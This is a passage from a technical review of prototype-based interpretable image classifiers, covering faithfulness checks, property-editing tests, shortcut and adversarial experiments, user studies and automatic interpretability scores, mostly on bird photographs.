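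Two qualifications apply. First, the parts include some background. On average, 81% of the area that the model treats as the object is bird, and the model can also use the background that makes up the other fifth or so. In a few photographs of hummingbirds, the area includes the feeder or flower too. The picture is still faithful, because the evidence does come from those pixels, but a viewer who reads the part as "the head" may be wrong about what the model used. Second, the model uses the whole image to locate the parts, so the guarantee covers the evidence taken from each part, given its outline, but not the choice of the outline.

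### A checking procedure

The following steps work for most classifiers that show prototypes or parts as patches. The last two steps need object outlines or a suspected shortcut to test.

1. **Compute the receptive field.** Calculate it for several cells, including one at a corner, and draw it on the photograph. For a vision transformer with ordinary attention, assume that it is the whole image. If it is much larger than the displayed box, the box needs testing.
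2. **Make more than one map.** For each prototype, find the cell with the highest similarity and explain that cell's score with upsampling, PRP and SmoothGrads. Do this for the prototype's training photograph and for test photographs, because a map can be right in one and wrong in the other.
3. **Run the deletion test.** Remove the top 0.1%, 0.2% and so on up to 2% of the pixels, and average the remaining share of the similarity. Do the same with a random map, smoothed in the same way. Use at least 50 photographs, and compare maps only within one model. Discard any map that is not clearly better than random.
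4. **Change the inside and the outside separately.** Replace everything outside the box and record the similarity, then restore the photograph and replace only the inside. In a faithful picture, the first change has little effect and the second has a large one. Repeat with the average colour, a blur and noise, because any single filling can look like evidence to the encoder.
5. **Count the patches that miss the object.** If outlines are available, use the map that did best in the deletion test. Treat a prototype as background only if it stays off the object in this map, and look at the patches that are mostly background even if they touch the object.
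6. **Test suspected shortcuts on the model itself.** Add the watermark, sticker or background to test images, or remove it, and measure the change in accuracy. If you delete the prototypes that seem responsible, retrain the final layer and measure again, since the remaining prototypes may have learned the same shortcut.

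## Finding out which property of a patch the model responds to

Even a box that passes these tests doesn't show which property of the patch the model responded to. Suppose the crop for a red-winged blackbird prototype shows the red patch on the bird's shoulder, and a deletion test confirms that the score comes from there. The encoder may have matched the red, the outline of the patch, the texture of the feathers, their position beside a black wing, or something in the pixels that people can't see. If it matched the red, we would expect a cardinal to score high too, whereas if it matched the outline, we would expect a high score for a blackbird with a yellow shoulder.

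In a patch of 7 × 7 pixels learned from handwritten digits, the model can respond to little except shape and brightness, because the patch has no hue, its background is empty, and a pen stroke has no texture at that size. Photographs leave more possibilities. Displaying several crops per prototype helps to narrow them down, but ten crops of red shoulders still have both colour and outline in common, so the model could be responding to either.

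People and networks may also judge similarity by different properties. *This Looks Like That, Because ... Explaining Prototypes for Interpretable Image Recognition* (Nauta, Jutte and colleagues, 2020) cites studies in which people judge similarity mainly by shape, while networks trained on ImageNet rely heavily on texture. It also cites studies that found networks biased towards shape or colour, so a viewer can't just assume a texture bias and correct for it.

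### Altering one property at a time

Nauta and colleagues test a prototype by changing one property of a photograph and measuring how far the similarity score falls. They use five edits:

| Property | Edit | Setting |
|---|---|---|
| Contrast | blend the photograph with a uniform grey of its average brightness | 0.45 |
| Saturation | blend the photograph with its own greyscale version | 0.7 |
| Hue | shift all hues around the colour circle | 0.1 |
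| Shape | displace the pixels along a sine wave, horizontally and vertically | tuned to match |
| Texture | smooth out fine detail with a denoising filter | strength 4 |

A contrast or saturation setting of 1 would leave the photograph unchanged. The hue setting is a tenth of the colour circle, or 36 degrees, which turns blue into purple. The researchers tuned the settings until each edit moved the latent codes of the training photographs by the same average distance, so that the encoder reacts about equally strongly to all five.

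The local importance of a property, for one prototype and one photograph, is

φ_local = g − ĝ

where g is the similarity before the edit and ĝ the similarity after it, both at the same cell. The global importance describes the prototype in general. It is an average over all training photographs, weighted by the original similarity:

φ_global = Σ (φ_local · g) / Σ g

Suppose, with invented numbers, the shoulder prototype has a squared distance of 0.02 to a test photograph. ProtoPNet's formula then gives a similarity of 3.93 (with ε = 0.0001). If the hue edit raises the squared distance to 0.1, the similarity falls to 2.40, so hue has a local importance of 1.53. If smoothing the texture raises the squared distance only to 0.022, texture has an importance of 0.09, so the red evidently matters much more here than the feather detail.

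The global score weights local importance by similarity, so that photographs without the part have little effect. Suppose three training photographs have similarities of 4, 2 and 0.1, and hue has a local importance of 1.5, 0.6 and 0 in them. The plain average is 0.70. The last photograph shows no red shoulder, so its zero isn't evidence about hue, and it barely lowers the weighted average, which is 1.18.

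### Red feet, red eyes and spots

Nauta and colleagues applied the test to the 2,000 prototypes of a ProtoPNet that classified 78.3% of the bird photographs correctly. One crop showed red, webbed feet. Hue was its dominant property and shape had little importance, although a viewer would probably take the crop to stand for webbed feet. The most similar test photographs from other species showed red feet that were not webbed, which supported the test's result.

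Another crop showed a red eye, but hue had rather low importance, and the prototype also matched birds with black eyes. These birds shared a pattern of dark and light stripes around the eye. A green crop from a spotted catbird likewise matched a patch of a different colour on another species because of its texture, contrast and shape, so this prototype seems to represent the spots.

Crops that look alike can also stand for different properties. Four prototypes of the white pelican looked very similar, but one depended mostly on shape and contrast, two on hue and one on texture. A single prototype can match different photographs for different reasons. One depended most on shape overall, but some test photographs scored highly against it because of hue, texture or contrast instead. The local scores for a photograph are therefore worth computing as well as the global ones.

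There is no correct answer to compare these scores with, so Nauta and colleagues checked whether they are stable. They computed the global scores on both the training and test photographs, and state that the two sets of scores do not differ significantly. However, they support this with very small p-values from a test for a difference between two averages, which are evidence that the averages do differ. The difference may be too small to matter, but the published test doesn't show that. The photographs of red feet and striped faces are better evidence, although they are a few selected cases.

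### What the edits can miss

Editing one property of a patch can also change another. Nauta and colleagues mention that smoothing the texture may slightly change shapes too. Similarly, shifting the hue can change the brightness. If we shift a red of (200, 0, 0) by 36 degrees, it becomes an orange of (200, 120, 0), and its grey value rises from 60 to 130. A prototype that responds to a dark area beside a light one could then seem to respond to hue. Rescaling each pixel to its original brightness after the shift avoids this.

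The edits also have to be small, because a strongly altered photograph is unlike anything in the training data and the encoder's output may be erratic. But a small edit can miss the effect of a property that the prototype matches over a broad range. If a prototype matches every warm colour, changing red to orange will barely alter the similarity, so hue will seem unimportant even if the prototype never matches blue. Shifting the hue in steps around the whole colour circle and plotting the similarity at each step would show which colours the prototype matches, though some of the edited photographs may look unnatural.

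Each edit changes the whole photograph, and a cell's receptive field may cover most of it. A fall in similarity after a hue shift could therefore come from the green leaves behind the bird. Applying the edit only inside the box, and then only outside it, would separate the effect of changing the patch from the effect of changing its surroundings.

The scores are easiest to compare between properties of the same prototype in the same photograph. ProtoPNet's formula is steepest near an exact match, so a prototype with close matches will tend to have high importance scores for every property.

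Finally, the list of properties is incomplete. Nauta and colleagues left out position, size and angle on the grounds that networks of this kind are largely insensitive to them, and they left out overall brightness because human vision depends more on contrast. A designer who suspects one of these matters can add an edit for it, but this is harder with a property nobody has thought of.

### A cue that people don't notice

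In *This Looks Like That... Does it?*, Hoffmann, Fanconi and colleagues (2021) planted such a property in the bird photographs. They argue that ProtoPNet's explanations are understandable only if the network gives two patches a high similarity exactly when a person finds them similar. Each of their two experiments tests one direction of this condition.

In one experiment, they picked 100 of the 200 species at random and saved their training photographs as JPEG files at 20% quality. JPEG compression makes image files smaller by discarding fine detail, which leaves faint traces that people barely notice. A similar difference between classes could easily arise by accident if their photographs came from different sources.

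The researchers then took compressed test photographs that the network classified correctly, noted the prototype most similar to each, and gave the network the uncompressed versions. In the examples they show, the similarity to that prototype fell sharply, although the two versions look alike. The scores did not all fall by the same proportion, so a different prototype often became the most similar.

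The accuracy figures show how much the network relied on the compression. The last two rows are for a remedy, in which the researchers compressed every training photograph with a probability of 50%, whatever its species:

| Training photographs | Test photographs | ResNet-18 | ResNet-34 | VGG-19 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| all uncompressed | all uncompressed | 75.8% | 79.6% | 76.4% |
| 100 species compressed | same 100 species compressed | 80.2% | 82.1% | 81.1% |
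| 100 species compressed | all uncompressed | 44.8% | 46.1% | 49.6% |
| compressed at random | same 100 species compressed | 74.7% | 76.6% | 74.6% |
| compressed at random | all uncompressed | 76.3% | 77.7% | 76.3% |

Accuracy is higher in the second row than in the first, presumably because the compression narrows the choice to half of the species. The test photographs of the 100 species that were never compressed are the same in the second and third rows, so the entire loss in the third row comes from the other 100. If both halves were equally easy before, accuracy on those other 100 species fell from about 80% to between 9% and 18%, depending on the encoder.

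The explanation shows none of this, only a bird's head next to a similar bird's head. Testing the box would not reveal it either, because the traces of compression lie in the same pixels as the head. Deleting those pixels removes both, so the box passes the test. The smoothing edit of Nauta and colleagues might detect the effect, since a denoising filter probably removes some of the traces, but the effect would appear as high importance for texture, which a viewer would take to mean plumage.

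Random compression during training largely solved the problem and lowered accuracy on uncompressed photographs by at most two percentage points. The similarities became much steadier, though not completely steady. But this remedy only works if the designer knows about the cue in advance. Hoffmann and colleagues suspect that noise in MRI and ultrasound images could have the same effect, where a doctor would find it harder to notice. A sensible precaution is to check whether the files of each class came from the same devices and were processed in the same way.

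### Moving a head to the stomach

The other experiment starts from a test photograph in which a prototype of a bird's head correctly matches the head. Hoffmann and colleagues search for a small change to the pixels that lowers the similarity at the head and raises it somewhere else, such as the stomach. They alter only the relevant regions and change no colour value by more than 8 on a scale of 0 to 255. In their examples, the altered photograph looks the same to a person and the network still predicts the right species, but the head prototype now matches the stomach better than it had matched the head.

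The attack was tested on 200 correctly classified photographs. It tried to move each of the five prototypes most similar to a photograph to another place, and it succeeded if at least one moved. The success rate was 99.5% with ResNet-18 and 93.0% with ResNet-34. Adversarial training, which alters the training photographs with noise designed to mislead the model, reduced these rates to 34.0% and 27.0%. It also reduced ordinary accuracy from 75.8% to 56.3% with ResNet-18 and from 79.6% to 58.8% with ResNet-34.

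Noise of this kind doesn't arise by chance, so the experiment is weak evidence about everyday photographs. It does show that a high similarity score doesn't guarantee a visible likeness. The JPEG experiment is more worrying in practice because the model fails without anyone attacking it.

Later designs are meant to bring the two kinds of similarity closer. Elhadri and colleagues list several, including PIP-Net, which first trains its encoder to assign the same components to matching patches in two altered versions of a photograph. This should make the components less sensitive to the alterations the designer included, but there is no reason to expect them to be less sensitive to others.

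### Separating colour from shape and texture

A designer can also build the model so that it has to keep some properties apart. Pach, Lewandowska and colleagues (2024), in *LucidPPN*, object that a statement such as "colour is important" only raises the question of which colour. Their classifier has two branches:

1. **Shape and texture.** A convolutional network receives a greyscale version of the photograph and produces a grid of 28 × 28 cells. For every species and every body part, each cell has a score between 0 and 1.
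2. **Colour.** A much smaller network receives the colour photograph reduced to 28 × 28 pixels. It processes each pixel separately, so it can't detect any shape, and it produces scores for the same species and parts.
3. **Combination.** The model multiplies the two scores in each cell and keeps the highest product for each part. The score of a species is the average over its parts.

If a cell scores 0.9 for the shape and texture of a certain species' head but only 0.2 for its colour, the product is 0.18. With a colour score of 0.9, it would be 0.81. A viewer who sees both scores can tell that the head matched in shape and texture but not in colour.

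During training, a separate network divides each photograph into body parts without part labels, so that the same position in the list stands for the same part in every species. The loss also rewards the grey branch for classifying correctly on its own. The display for each part has five grey crops, a bar with the matching colours and five colour crops.

The table compares the accuracy of the model, with 12 parts per class, with that of PIP-Net. The last column gives the difference between the grey branch alone and both branches together, from a separate comparison:

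| Collection | PIP-Net | LucidPPN | Points added by colour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Birds (CUB-200-2011) | 84.3% | 81.5% | 1.4 |
| Stanford Cars | 88.2% | 91.6% | 0.0 |
| Stanford Dogs | 80.8% | 79.4% | 0.3 |
| Oxford Flowers | 91.8% | 95.0% | 1.7 |

Colour adds nothing for cars, which makes sense because the same model comes in many colours. It is more surprising that colour adds so little for birds. One reason may be that the loss pushes the grey branch to do as much as it can, which leaves little for the colour branch to add. The grey branch can also distinguish some colours by their brightness. For example, a red shoulder of (200, 0, 0) has a grey value of 60, while a yellow one of (200, 200, 0) has a grey value of 177.

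Pach and colleagues also shifted the hues of the bird photographs at random while keeping the brightness of each pixel the same. PIP-Net's accuracy fell from 83.9% to 53.0%, and LucidPPN's from 81.9% to 71.7%. LucidPPN's grey branch on its own stayed at 80.3%, as it must if its input doesn't change. PIP-Net evidently relies on colour for many of its decisions, which can't be learned from its crops.

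In a user study, 60 people each answered ten questions, half of them with LucidPPN's explanations and half with PIP-Net's. They saw the evidence for the model's two most likely species, without the scores, and had to say which one the model had chosen. They were right 67.9% of the time with LucidPPN and 60.0% with PIP-Net, compared with 50% for guessing.

This is modest evidence for separating colour. The p-value was 0.044 in a one-sided test and would be about 0.09 in a two-sided one. Some of the improvement may also come from the layout, because LucidPPN always showed four parts and marked their positions on a drawing of a bird, while PIP-Net showed one to four parts.

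The model processes shape and texture in the same branch, and Pach and colleagues know of no general way to separate them. Its boxes can also be misplaced, as in other classifiers of this family.

### Putting the property into words

A display that named the property, for example "red shoulder", would be convenient, and language models can now write such descriptions easily. *Diverse Prototypical Ensembles Improve Robustness to Subpopulation Shift* (2025) used ChatGPT to interpret the ten validation photographs closest to each prototype. One description begins "Compact-bodied diving birds with rounded silhouettes", and according to the accompanying text, many of these water birds appear on land or among bamboo. Both observations may be correct, but they don't show whether the model grouped the photographs by the birds' shape or by the bamboo.

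Elhadri and colleagues point out that such a description shows only what the language model detects in the crops, whereas a controlled edit tests the classifier itself. A description can still suggest a property that the designer had not considered, which an edit can then test.

*Guided SAM* (2025) and YoursProtoP, the method in *Personalized Interpretability* (2025), also rely on people. *Guided SAM* uses CLIP, a network trained to match images with text, to rank unnamed prototypes by how well they fit the name of a part, such as "wheel". A person then confirms or rejects each one. This shows which part a prototype matches, but not which of the part's properties matter. YoursProtoP asks users whether a prototype's patches belong together. If they don't, the user sorts them into two groups, the method splits the prototype accordingly, and the user judges whether the new prototypes are more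 consistent. Users can only sort by what they can see, so they would accept a prototype that responds to image compression.

Another approach is to train the model on named properties from the start. A concept bottleneck model first predicts labelled concepts, such as breast colour, and then predicts the class from these. However, the output called "red breast" may respond to something else that usually accompanies a red breast in the training photographs. *SUB* (2025) tests this with synthetic pictures of familiar species that have one attribute replaced, such as a European goldfinch with a black crown or a blue jay with a hummingbird's beak. If the model still predicts the goldfinch's usual crown colour, its crown-colour output has probably learned to recognise the species.

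The same kind of picture would also work for testing a prototype. A picture of a blackbird with a yellow shoulder is a more natural test image than one with all its hues shifted. But the generator may also change other details, so someone has to compare the pictures.

Labels can also help to examine the latent vectors directly. *Metonymy in vision models undermines attention-based interpretability* (2026) assigns 248 labelled bird attributes to seven body parts and tests how well part features predict the attributes of each part. If a simple classifier can predict a part's colour from its vector, the vector contains information about that colour. This doesn't show that the prototype's similarity score depends on the colour. Testing that again requires editing the colour.

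*DisParQ* (Pardyl, Gairola and colleagues, 2026) separates what a patch shows from how it looks, without using labels or language. It works on the features of DINOv2, a large vision transformer trained without labels. It assigns every location in an image to one of 1,024 learned concepts, with at most 16 concepts per image. For each concept, it averages the features over the concept's region and subtracts the concept's reference vector. It then replaces the difference with the nearest combination of entries from a learned list, and this combination is the attribute. For example, the concept might be "wheel" and the attribute the type of wheel.

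A simple classifier that uses only the concepts and attributes reached 83.2% on ImageNet, against 83.4% with the original features, so together they keep nearly all the information the classifier needs. But the attribute has no name, and it covers every difference between this wheel and the reference wheel. It may still mix colour, shape and texture, and a viewer has to infer the role of each from examples.

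### How interpretable is a deep prototype classifier?

These results bear on the objection by Saralajew and colleagues that a deep prototype classifier is at best partially interpretable because its encoder remains a black box. In the 2024 paper, they apply this objection to their own deep model too. They write that its components are complex and require expert knowledge to interpret, and that what a user sees in them may depend largely on what the user already believes.

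The case for the other side rests on how the classifier reaches its decision. Elhadri and colleagues summarise why researchers consider ProtoPNet interpretable. Its last layer is a simple weighted sum, its decision depends only on the similarities to the prototypes, and projection makes each prototype identical to a patch of a real training photograph. An explanation added to an ordinary network afterwards has none of these advantages. If a ProtoPNet display shows that a head prototype contributed 6.5 points, those points were part of the species' score, and a designer can remove the prototype and observe the effect.

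These points are true but don't answer the objection, because projection shows where a vector came from and the weighted sum shows how much its similarity counted, but neither explains what made the patches similar. The networks in the JPEG experiment had projected prototypes and a simple last layer, and a viewer would still have misunderstood them. Projection also ties prototypes to meaningful data less closely than it seems to. In *Birds look like cars*, Baniecki and Biecek (2025) found that a bird classifier kept most of its accuracy with prototypes taken from photographs of cars, often by matching colours.

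"Partially interpretable" therefore seems a fair description, though how much remains opaque can vary. Hoffmann and colleagues do not dispute that prototypes are useful, and they present their results as a call for caution. A designer can learn one fact about the encoder by changing only the hue, without inspecting the encoder's internals. Many such facts can be collected this way, but they cannot rule out a cue that nobody has tested.

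A designer can test the full range of inputs to a simple enough encoder. The colour branch of LucidPPN processes one pixel at a time, so its response to a part depends only on three colour values. Pach and colleagues fed it 125 evenly spaced colours and counted how many scored below 0.5 to measure how selective it is. A finer grid would give a practically complete list of the colours each prototype accepts. The grey branch can't be tested this way because it has far too many possible patches.

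## Testing whether people can use the pictures

The tests described so far help to establish whether a picture is faithful, and a designer can run nearly all of them without showing a picture to anyone. Finding out whether a picture is understandable requires testing it with people. Viewers should see a likeness where the model gives a high similarity score, and be able to tell from the pictures which class the model chose. They should also notice when the model is wrong, because catching mistakes is one of the main reasons for showing an explanation. Each ability needs its own task, since people who succeed at one may fail at another.

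Studies need to test whether people can use an explanation, as well as ask whether they understand it. For *HIVE*, Kim, Meister and colleagues (2021) ran 19 online studies of four explanation methods, including ProtoPNet and ProtoTree, with 50 participants per study. They recruited through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small paid tasks, and most participants knew little about machine learning. The prototype studies used photographs of birds, chosen because non-experts find the species hard to tell apart. After the task, participants rated their understanding of the method at 3.8 on average, where 3 means fair and 4 means good. The average fell to 3.5 after they learned how well they had done.

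### Seeing the similarity

Kim and colleagues asked participants to rate how similar each prototype looked to the region it matched. For ProtoTree, these ratings had practically no correlation with the model's scores (0.06). For ProtoPNet, the researchers used each prototype's rank instead of its score, and the correlations were −0.25 in one study and −0.52 in another. If people agree with the model, these correlations should be negative, presumably because rank 1 is the most similar.

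Neither ProtoPNet result was statistically significant, and Kim and colleagues conclude that people and the model judge similarity differently. But the p-values they report (0.49 and 0.12) come from a test on only ten data points, probably one for each rank. With so few points, a correlation has to be stronger than about −0.63 to be significant. The evidence that people and the model judge similarity differently is therefore much weaker for ProtoPNet than for ProtoTree.

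Davoodi, Mohammadizadehsamakosh and Komeili (2023), in *On the Interpretability of Part-Prototype Based Classifiers*, objected to rating scales because people use them differently, and to rectangular crops because they often include too much. They drew an outline around the area where the activation map exceeded 70%, and had participants compare two examples at a time. Participants could choose either example, both or neither. The images were colour photographs of birds, cars and animals such as foxes and wolves. The participants, again from Mechanical Turk, had to pass a qualification test but needed no specialist knowledge. The table shows four of the seven methods:

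| Method | Prototype shows a relevant part | Prototype and matched region look alike | Participants guess the model's class |
|---|---|---|---|
| TesNet | 95.2% | 43.0% | 92.9% |
| ProtoTree | 89.6% | 35.0% | not tested |
| ProtoPNet | 65.5% | 40.4% | 96.0% |
| ProtoPool | 61.1% | 31.7% | 48.8% |

The columns come from 1,304 pairs, 1,984 pairs and 607 explanations respectively. Nearly all of TesNet's prototypes made sense to people when viewed on their own, but fewer than half of its matches did. Davoodi and colleagues point out that a classifier can be right without a visible likeness, as long as the photograph is closer to a prototype of the right class than to any other. They trained a TesNet with one prototype for each of seven animal classes, and it was about 88% accurate even though the matched regions looked very different from the prototypes. Some of the poor matches may also come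 from misplaced outlines.

Results also depend on what participants are asked. *Towards Human-Interpretable Prototypes for Visual Assessment of Image Classification Models* (2022) asked 15 users whether each prototype helped to identify its class. The users judged only 27% of ProtoPNet's prototypes and 20% of ProtoTree's to be fully useful. A crop that clearly shows a bird's wing can pass Davoodi and colleagues' test without showing which bird it is.

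The most recent study gives better results. Pardyl and colleagues recruited 120 people through Clickworker, another marketplace for paid tasks, to compare DisParQ with PIP-Net and CFM, a method that names its concepts with words. The participants saw a prototype and a new colour image with four marked regions, and chose the region that they thought matched the prototype. They were right 69% of the time with DisParQ, 60% with PIP-Net and 53% with CFM, compared with 25% for guessing. They also rated DisParQ's prototypes the most consistent. The images came from collections of birds, cars and more general objects, and the researchers don't mention any expert participants.

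This task has a right answer, so it avoids the problem with rating scales. All three methods were part of the same study. The task shows that people can often tell where a prototype will match, but they may still be wrong about which of the part's properties the model responds to. The task also doesn't involve the model's prediction.

### Predicting the model's answer

Kim and colleagues showed participants four explanations of one photograph, each for a different species, and asked which species was correct. They used photographs that the prototype models had classified correctly, so the right answer was also the model's answer. Participants were right 54.5% of the time with ProtoPNet and 33.8% with ProtoTree, compared with 25% for guessing. Participants correctly answered 86.5% of questions about a simple example decision tree, so the low figure for ProtoTree was not due to confusion about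 how such trees work.

The participants behind the 96.0% for ProtoPNet in the table above had a much easier task, which explains the apparent contradiction. Davoodi and colleagues showed them the ten most similar prototypes, each with a class number and a confidence level relative to the top prototype. Participants could add up the confidence for each class number without looking at the pictures. The researchers also kept only photographs for which these ten prototypes were enough to give the model's usual prediction. For ProtoPool, only 12% of decisions on birds met this condition. The 96.0% is good evidence that people understand how prototypes combine to give a prediction, but little evidence about whether they can use the pictures.

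Kim and colleagues hid the scores, so their participants had to rely on the pictures. Later studies mostly use a simpler version with the model's two most likely classes, as in the LucidPPN study. Borycki, Trędowicz and colleagues (2025) used this version to test EPIC, a method that adds prototypes to an already trained classifier. EPIC learns a matrix that separates the channels of the last layer, then reverses the change before classification, so predictions stay the same. For each channel, the display shows the five training photographs that activate it most.

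The study recruited 60 participants from Clickworker for each of two colour image collections, birds and ImageNet. Their average age was 35, and they needed no expertise. Each participant answered 20 questions. They identified the model's class 55.0% of the time on birds and 56.8% on ImageNet. Both results are significantly better than guessing, but 55% is only 11 right answers out of 20, when guessing would average 10.

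Borycki and colleagues list these results beside those of other methods on birds: 51.5% for ProtoPNet, 60.0% for PIP-Net, 62.1% for ProtoConcepts and 67.9% for LucidPPN. The figures for PIP-Net and LucidPPN match those in the LucidPPN study, so they come from different participants who saw different displays. The list is therefore a rough guide to how well people have done, not a direct comparison.

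### Noticing a wrong answer

In another task, participants see one prediction with its explanation and say whether they think it is correct. The share of right predictions they accept means little by itself, because someone who accepts everything would score 100%. The difference between the shares of right and wrong predictions they accept is more informative, and would be zero for guessing. Kim and colleagues tested ProtoPNet and ProtoTree in this way, and Borycki and colleagues report results for EPIC and for InfoDisent, a related method that replaces the classifier's last layer:

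| Method | Photographs | Right predictions accepted | Wrong predictions accepted | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProtoPNet | birds | 73.2% | 53.6% | 19.6 |
| ProtoTree | birds | 66.0% | 62.8% | 3.2 |
| InfoDisent | birds | 80.7% | 57.3% | 23.4 |
| InfoDisent | ImageNet | 60.2% | 44.7% | 15.5 |
| EPIC | birds | 61.1% | 70.6% | −9.5 |
| EPIC | ImageNet | 63.7% | 55.3% | 8.4 |

With EPIC's explanations of bird photographs, people accepted wrong predictions more often than right ones. A wrongly predicted species usually looks much like the right one, so its prototypes can seem just as convincing. This could explain similar acceptance rates for right and wrong predictions, while the higher rate for wrong ones may be due to the particular photographs in the study. In every row except one, people accepted more than half of the wrong predictions. Kim and colleagues call this confirmation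 bias, a tendency to see an explanation as support for the answer it comes with.

These studies have no group that judged predictions without prototypes, so they can't show whether the pictures made people more trusting. *Principal Prototype Analysis on Manifold for Interpretable Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a study with such a group, though its model was a program that had learned to drive a car in a simulated race, not an image classifier. One group of 25 people saw prototype images for each of the car's actions, and another 25 read only that no explanation was available. The group with prototypes was better at anticipating when the car would fail but didn't report more confidence overall. This is encouraging, but a driving program with a few actions is much easier to explain than a classifier with 200 species.

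All the prototype studies above used colour images, and none compared them with greyscale ones. Their pictures were mostly crops or whole photographs, not decoded prototypes or composite reconstructions. The studies therefore don't show whether the clear pictures learned from handwritten digits are easier to use. None reports recruiting ornithologists or other specialists, who might recognise details that crowd workers overlook. According to Elhadri and colleagues, researchers regard testing with experts on their real tasks as the best way to assess explanations, but rarely do it because of the cost.

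### What automatic scores measure instead

Automatic scores take less effort than tests with people because they need only the model and some labelled images. *Interpretable Image Classification via Non-parametric Part Prototype Learning* (Zhu, Fan and colleagues, 2025) proposes two such scores for classifiers whose prototypes repeatedly match the same part of a bird.

The distinctiveness score uses the prototypes of a photograph's correct class. A box of fixed size goes around the peak of each prototype's activation map. For every pair of boxes, the overlap is the area they share divided by the total area they cover. The score is one minus the average overlap over all pairs and all test photographs. If two of three boxes coincide and the third overlaps neither, the overlaps are 1, 0 and 0, so the score is 67%.

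Zhu and colleagues trained several models on bird images, using the same vision transformer and five prototypes per class. Prototype distinctiveness was 12.0% for ProtoPNet, 81.9% for TesNet and 94.5% for their own model, which clusters the latent patches of each class to obtain its prototypes. The models' accuracies differed by less than three percentage points, so comparing accuracy alone would not have revealed the repetition among ProtoPNet's prototypes.

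Prototypes scattered over the background would also be distinct. The comprehensiveness score is meant to catch this:

1. Rescale each activation map so that its lowest value is 0 and its highest is 1.
2. Keep the pixels above a chosen threshold.
3. Combine the areas kept for all prototypes of the correct class.
4. Divide the area that this region shares with the outline of the object by the area that the two cover together, and average over the test photographs.

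ProtoPNet scored very low, TesNet considerably higher and Zhu and colleagues' model highest. However, a single prototype that responded to the whole bird could get a perfect score without representing any part. The rescaling also gives every activation map a peak of 1, so a prototype that matches nothing in the photograph still contributes an area. Both scores use the activation map to locate the evidence, which is especially unreliable for a vision transformer.

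Schlinge and colleagues introduced 13 of their 22 measures themselves. Several of the 22 describe how many prototypes a model uses. Global size is the number of prototypes the model uses at all. Local size is the number whose similarity in a given photograph is more than a tenth of the highest one. The results for birds were as follows:

| Measure | ProtoPNet | ProtoPool | PIP-Net |
|---|---|---|---|
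| Accuracy | 70.2% | 67.3% | 74.0% |
| Global size | 2,000 | 205 | 858 |
| Local size | 1,348 | 168 | 68 |
| Negative weights for each positive weight | 0.25 | 0.54 | 0 |

Local size can mislead because it counts similarities and ignores weights. In this ProtoPNet, 99.3% of the weights between prototypes and species are zero, leaving an average of 14 nonzero weights per species. Most of the 1,348 prototypes therefore can't affect the predicted species' score. The accuracies are also lower than in the original papers, partly because the researchers gave all three models the same coarse grid.

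Schlinge and colleagues also measured how the prototypes behave. To test continuity, they slightly changed a photograph's brightness, contrast, colours, sharpness, noise and compression all at once, and recorded how much the similarities changed. PIP-Net was the most stable, as we would expect because it was trained on altered copies of photographs. To test contrastivity, they measured how far apart the best matches of different prototypes lie, and PIP-Net was nearly perfect. To test consistency, they measured how regularly a prototype covers the same labelled parts of a bird, and all three models did poorly.

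PIP-Net did best overall, and Schlinge and colleagues call it the most interpretable of the three. Its pictures still had the same problem as the others: the researchers could often guess from one image what a prototype stood for, but the matching training image showed something different. The measures did not detect this because none of them involves a viewer.

Automatic scores can also rank models differently from people. Zhu and colleagues found a distinctiveness of 89.6% for ProtoPool and 12.0% for ProtoPNet, but participants in a study by Davoodi and colleagues predicted ProtoPool's class only half as often as ProtoPNet's. The two studies used different encoders, so this is only a loose comparison. Kim and colleagues made a closer comparison for GradCAM, which produces heatmaps, and found almost no correlation between people's confidence in a prediction and three automatic scores for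 how well the heatmap located the object.

A classifier could have five prototypes that respond to traces of JPEG compression on a bird's head, wing, breast, tail and feet. It would score highly on distinctiveness and comprehensiveness, but every viewer would misunderstand all five pictures. A continuity test might reveal the problem, because its alterations include compression. Still, none of these scores measures whether a viewer sees the likeness, predicts the class or notices a mistake.

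### A small study with a random control

A designer can test all three abilities with about 80 people. The most important addition to the published designs is a control group that sees random patches instead of the prototypes. Borycki and colleagues did something similar for *ProDG* in 2026, asking people to choose between an explanation built from the model's most strongly activated class names and one built from random classes. But a random class may show a completely different animal, which makes the real explanation easy to pick out, so patches from the same species are a stricter test.

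1. **Prepare two displays.** One shows the real prototypes. The other replaces each with a patch of the same size from a random place on the object, in a random training photograph of the same class. For a component, which has no class, use the class of the photograph in its crop. Keep the layout and any scores identical.
2. **Assign people at random.** Each participant sees only one kind of display and isn't told which. Hide the class names, so that people can't rely on what they already know. If the pictures are for doctors, recruit doctors.
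3. **Test the similarity.** Show one patch and a new image with four marked regions of equal size, all on the object, and ask which region matches. The right answer in both groups is the region that the real prototype matched. The control group should be right about 25% of the time. If it does better, something about the marked regions is giving the answer away.
4. **Test prediction.** Show the patches for the model's two most likely classes without scores or weights, and ask which class the model chose. In half of the questions, use photographs that the model got wrong and for which its second choice was correct. Someone who only recognises the species will then be right half the time.
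5. **Test error detection.** Show one prediction with the full display, including scores and weights, and ask whether it is correct. Make half of the predictions wrong and tell participants so. Record the shares of right and wrong predictions they accept.
6. **Include checks.** Begin with practice questions, and add a few with obvious answers. Decide before the study which failures will exclude a participant.
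7. **Compare one score per person.** Answers from the same person are not independent. The standard deviation of 0.495 that Borycki and colleagues give for EPIC on ImageNet is that of single right-or-wrong answers, so their test may have treated each answer as a separate participant, which would make the result look more certain than it is.

Judging by the InfoDisent results, a realistic standard deviation between participants is about 15 percentage points with 20 questions per task. A study would then need around 36 people per group for an 80% chance of detecting a 10-point difference, or 40 to allow for a few exclusions. Detecting a 5-point difference would take about 140 per group. If each question takes 20 seconds, the three tasks last 20 minutes. At the $12 an hour that Kim and colleagues paid, 80 participants would cost $320 plus the marketplace's fees.

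To find out whether colour matters, the designer can train the same model on grey copies of the photographs and add two groups of participants, one shown that model's prototypes and the other shown random grey patches. The designer should then compare how much the real prototypes improve on random patches in colour and in grey, because the grey photographs may be harder for everyone.

If the real prototypes help people find the matching region but not detect errors, they are useful for explaining what the model compares, but people shouldn't rely on them to catch its mistakes. If people accept as many wrong predictions with random patches as with prototypes, the choice of patches doesn't affect their trust, and any photographs of the species would have been equally persuasive.
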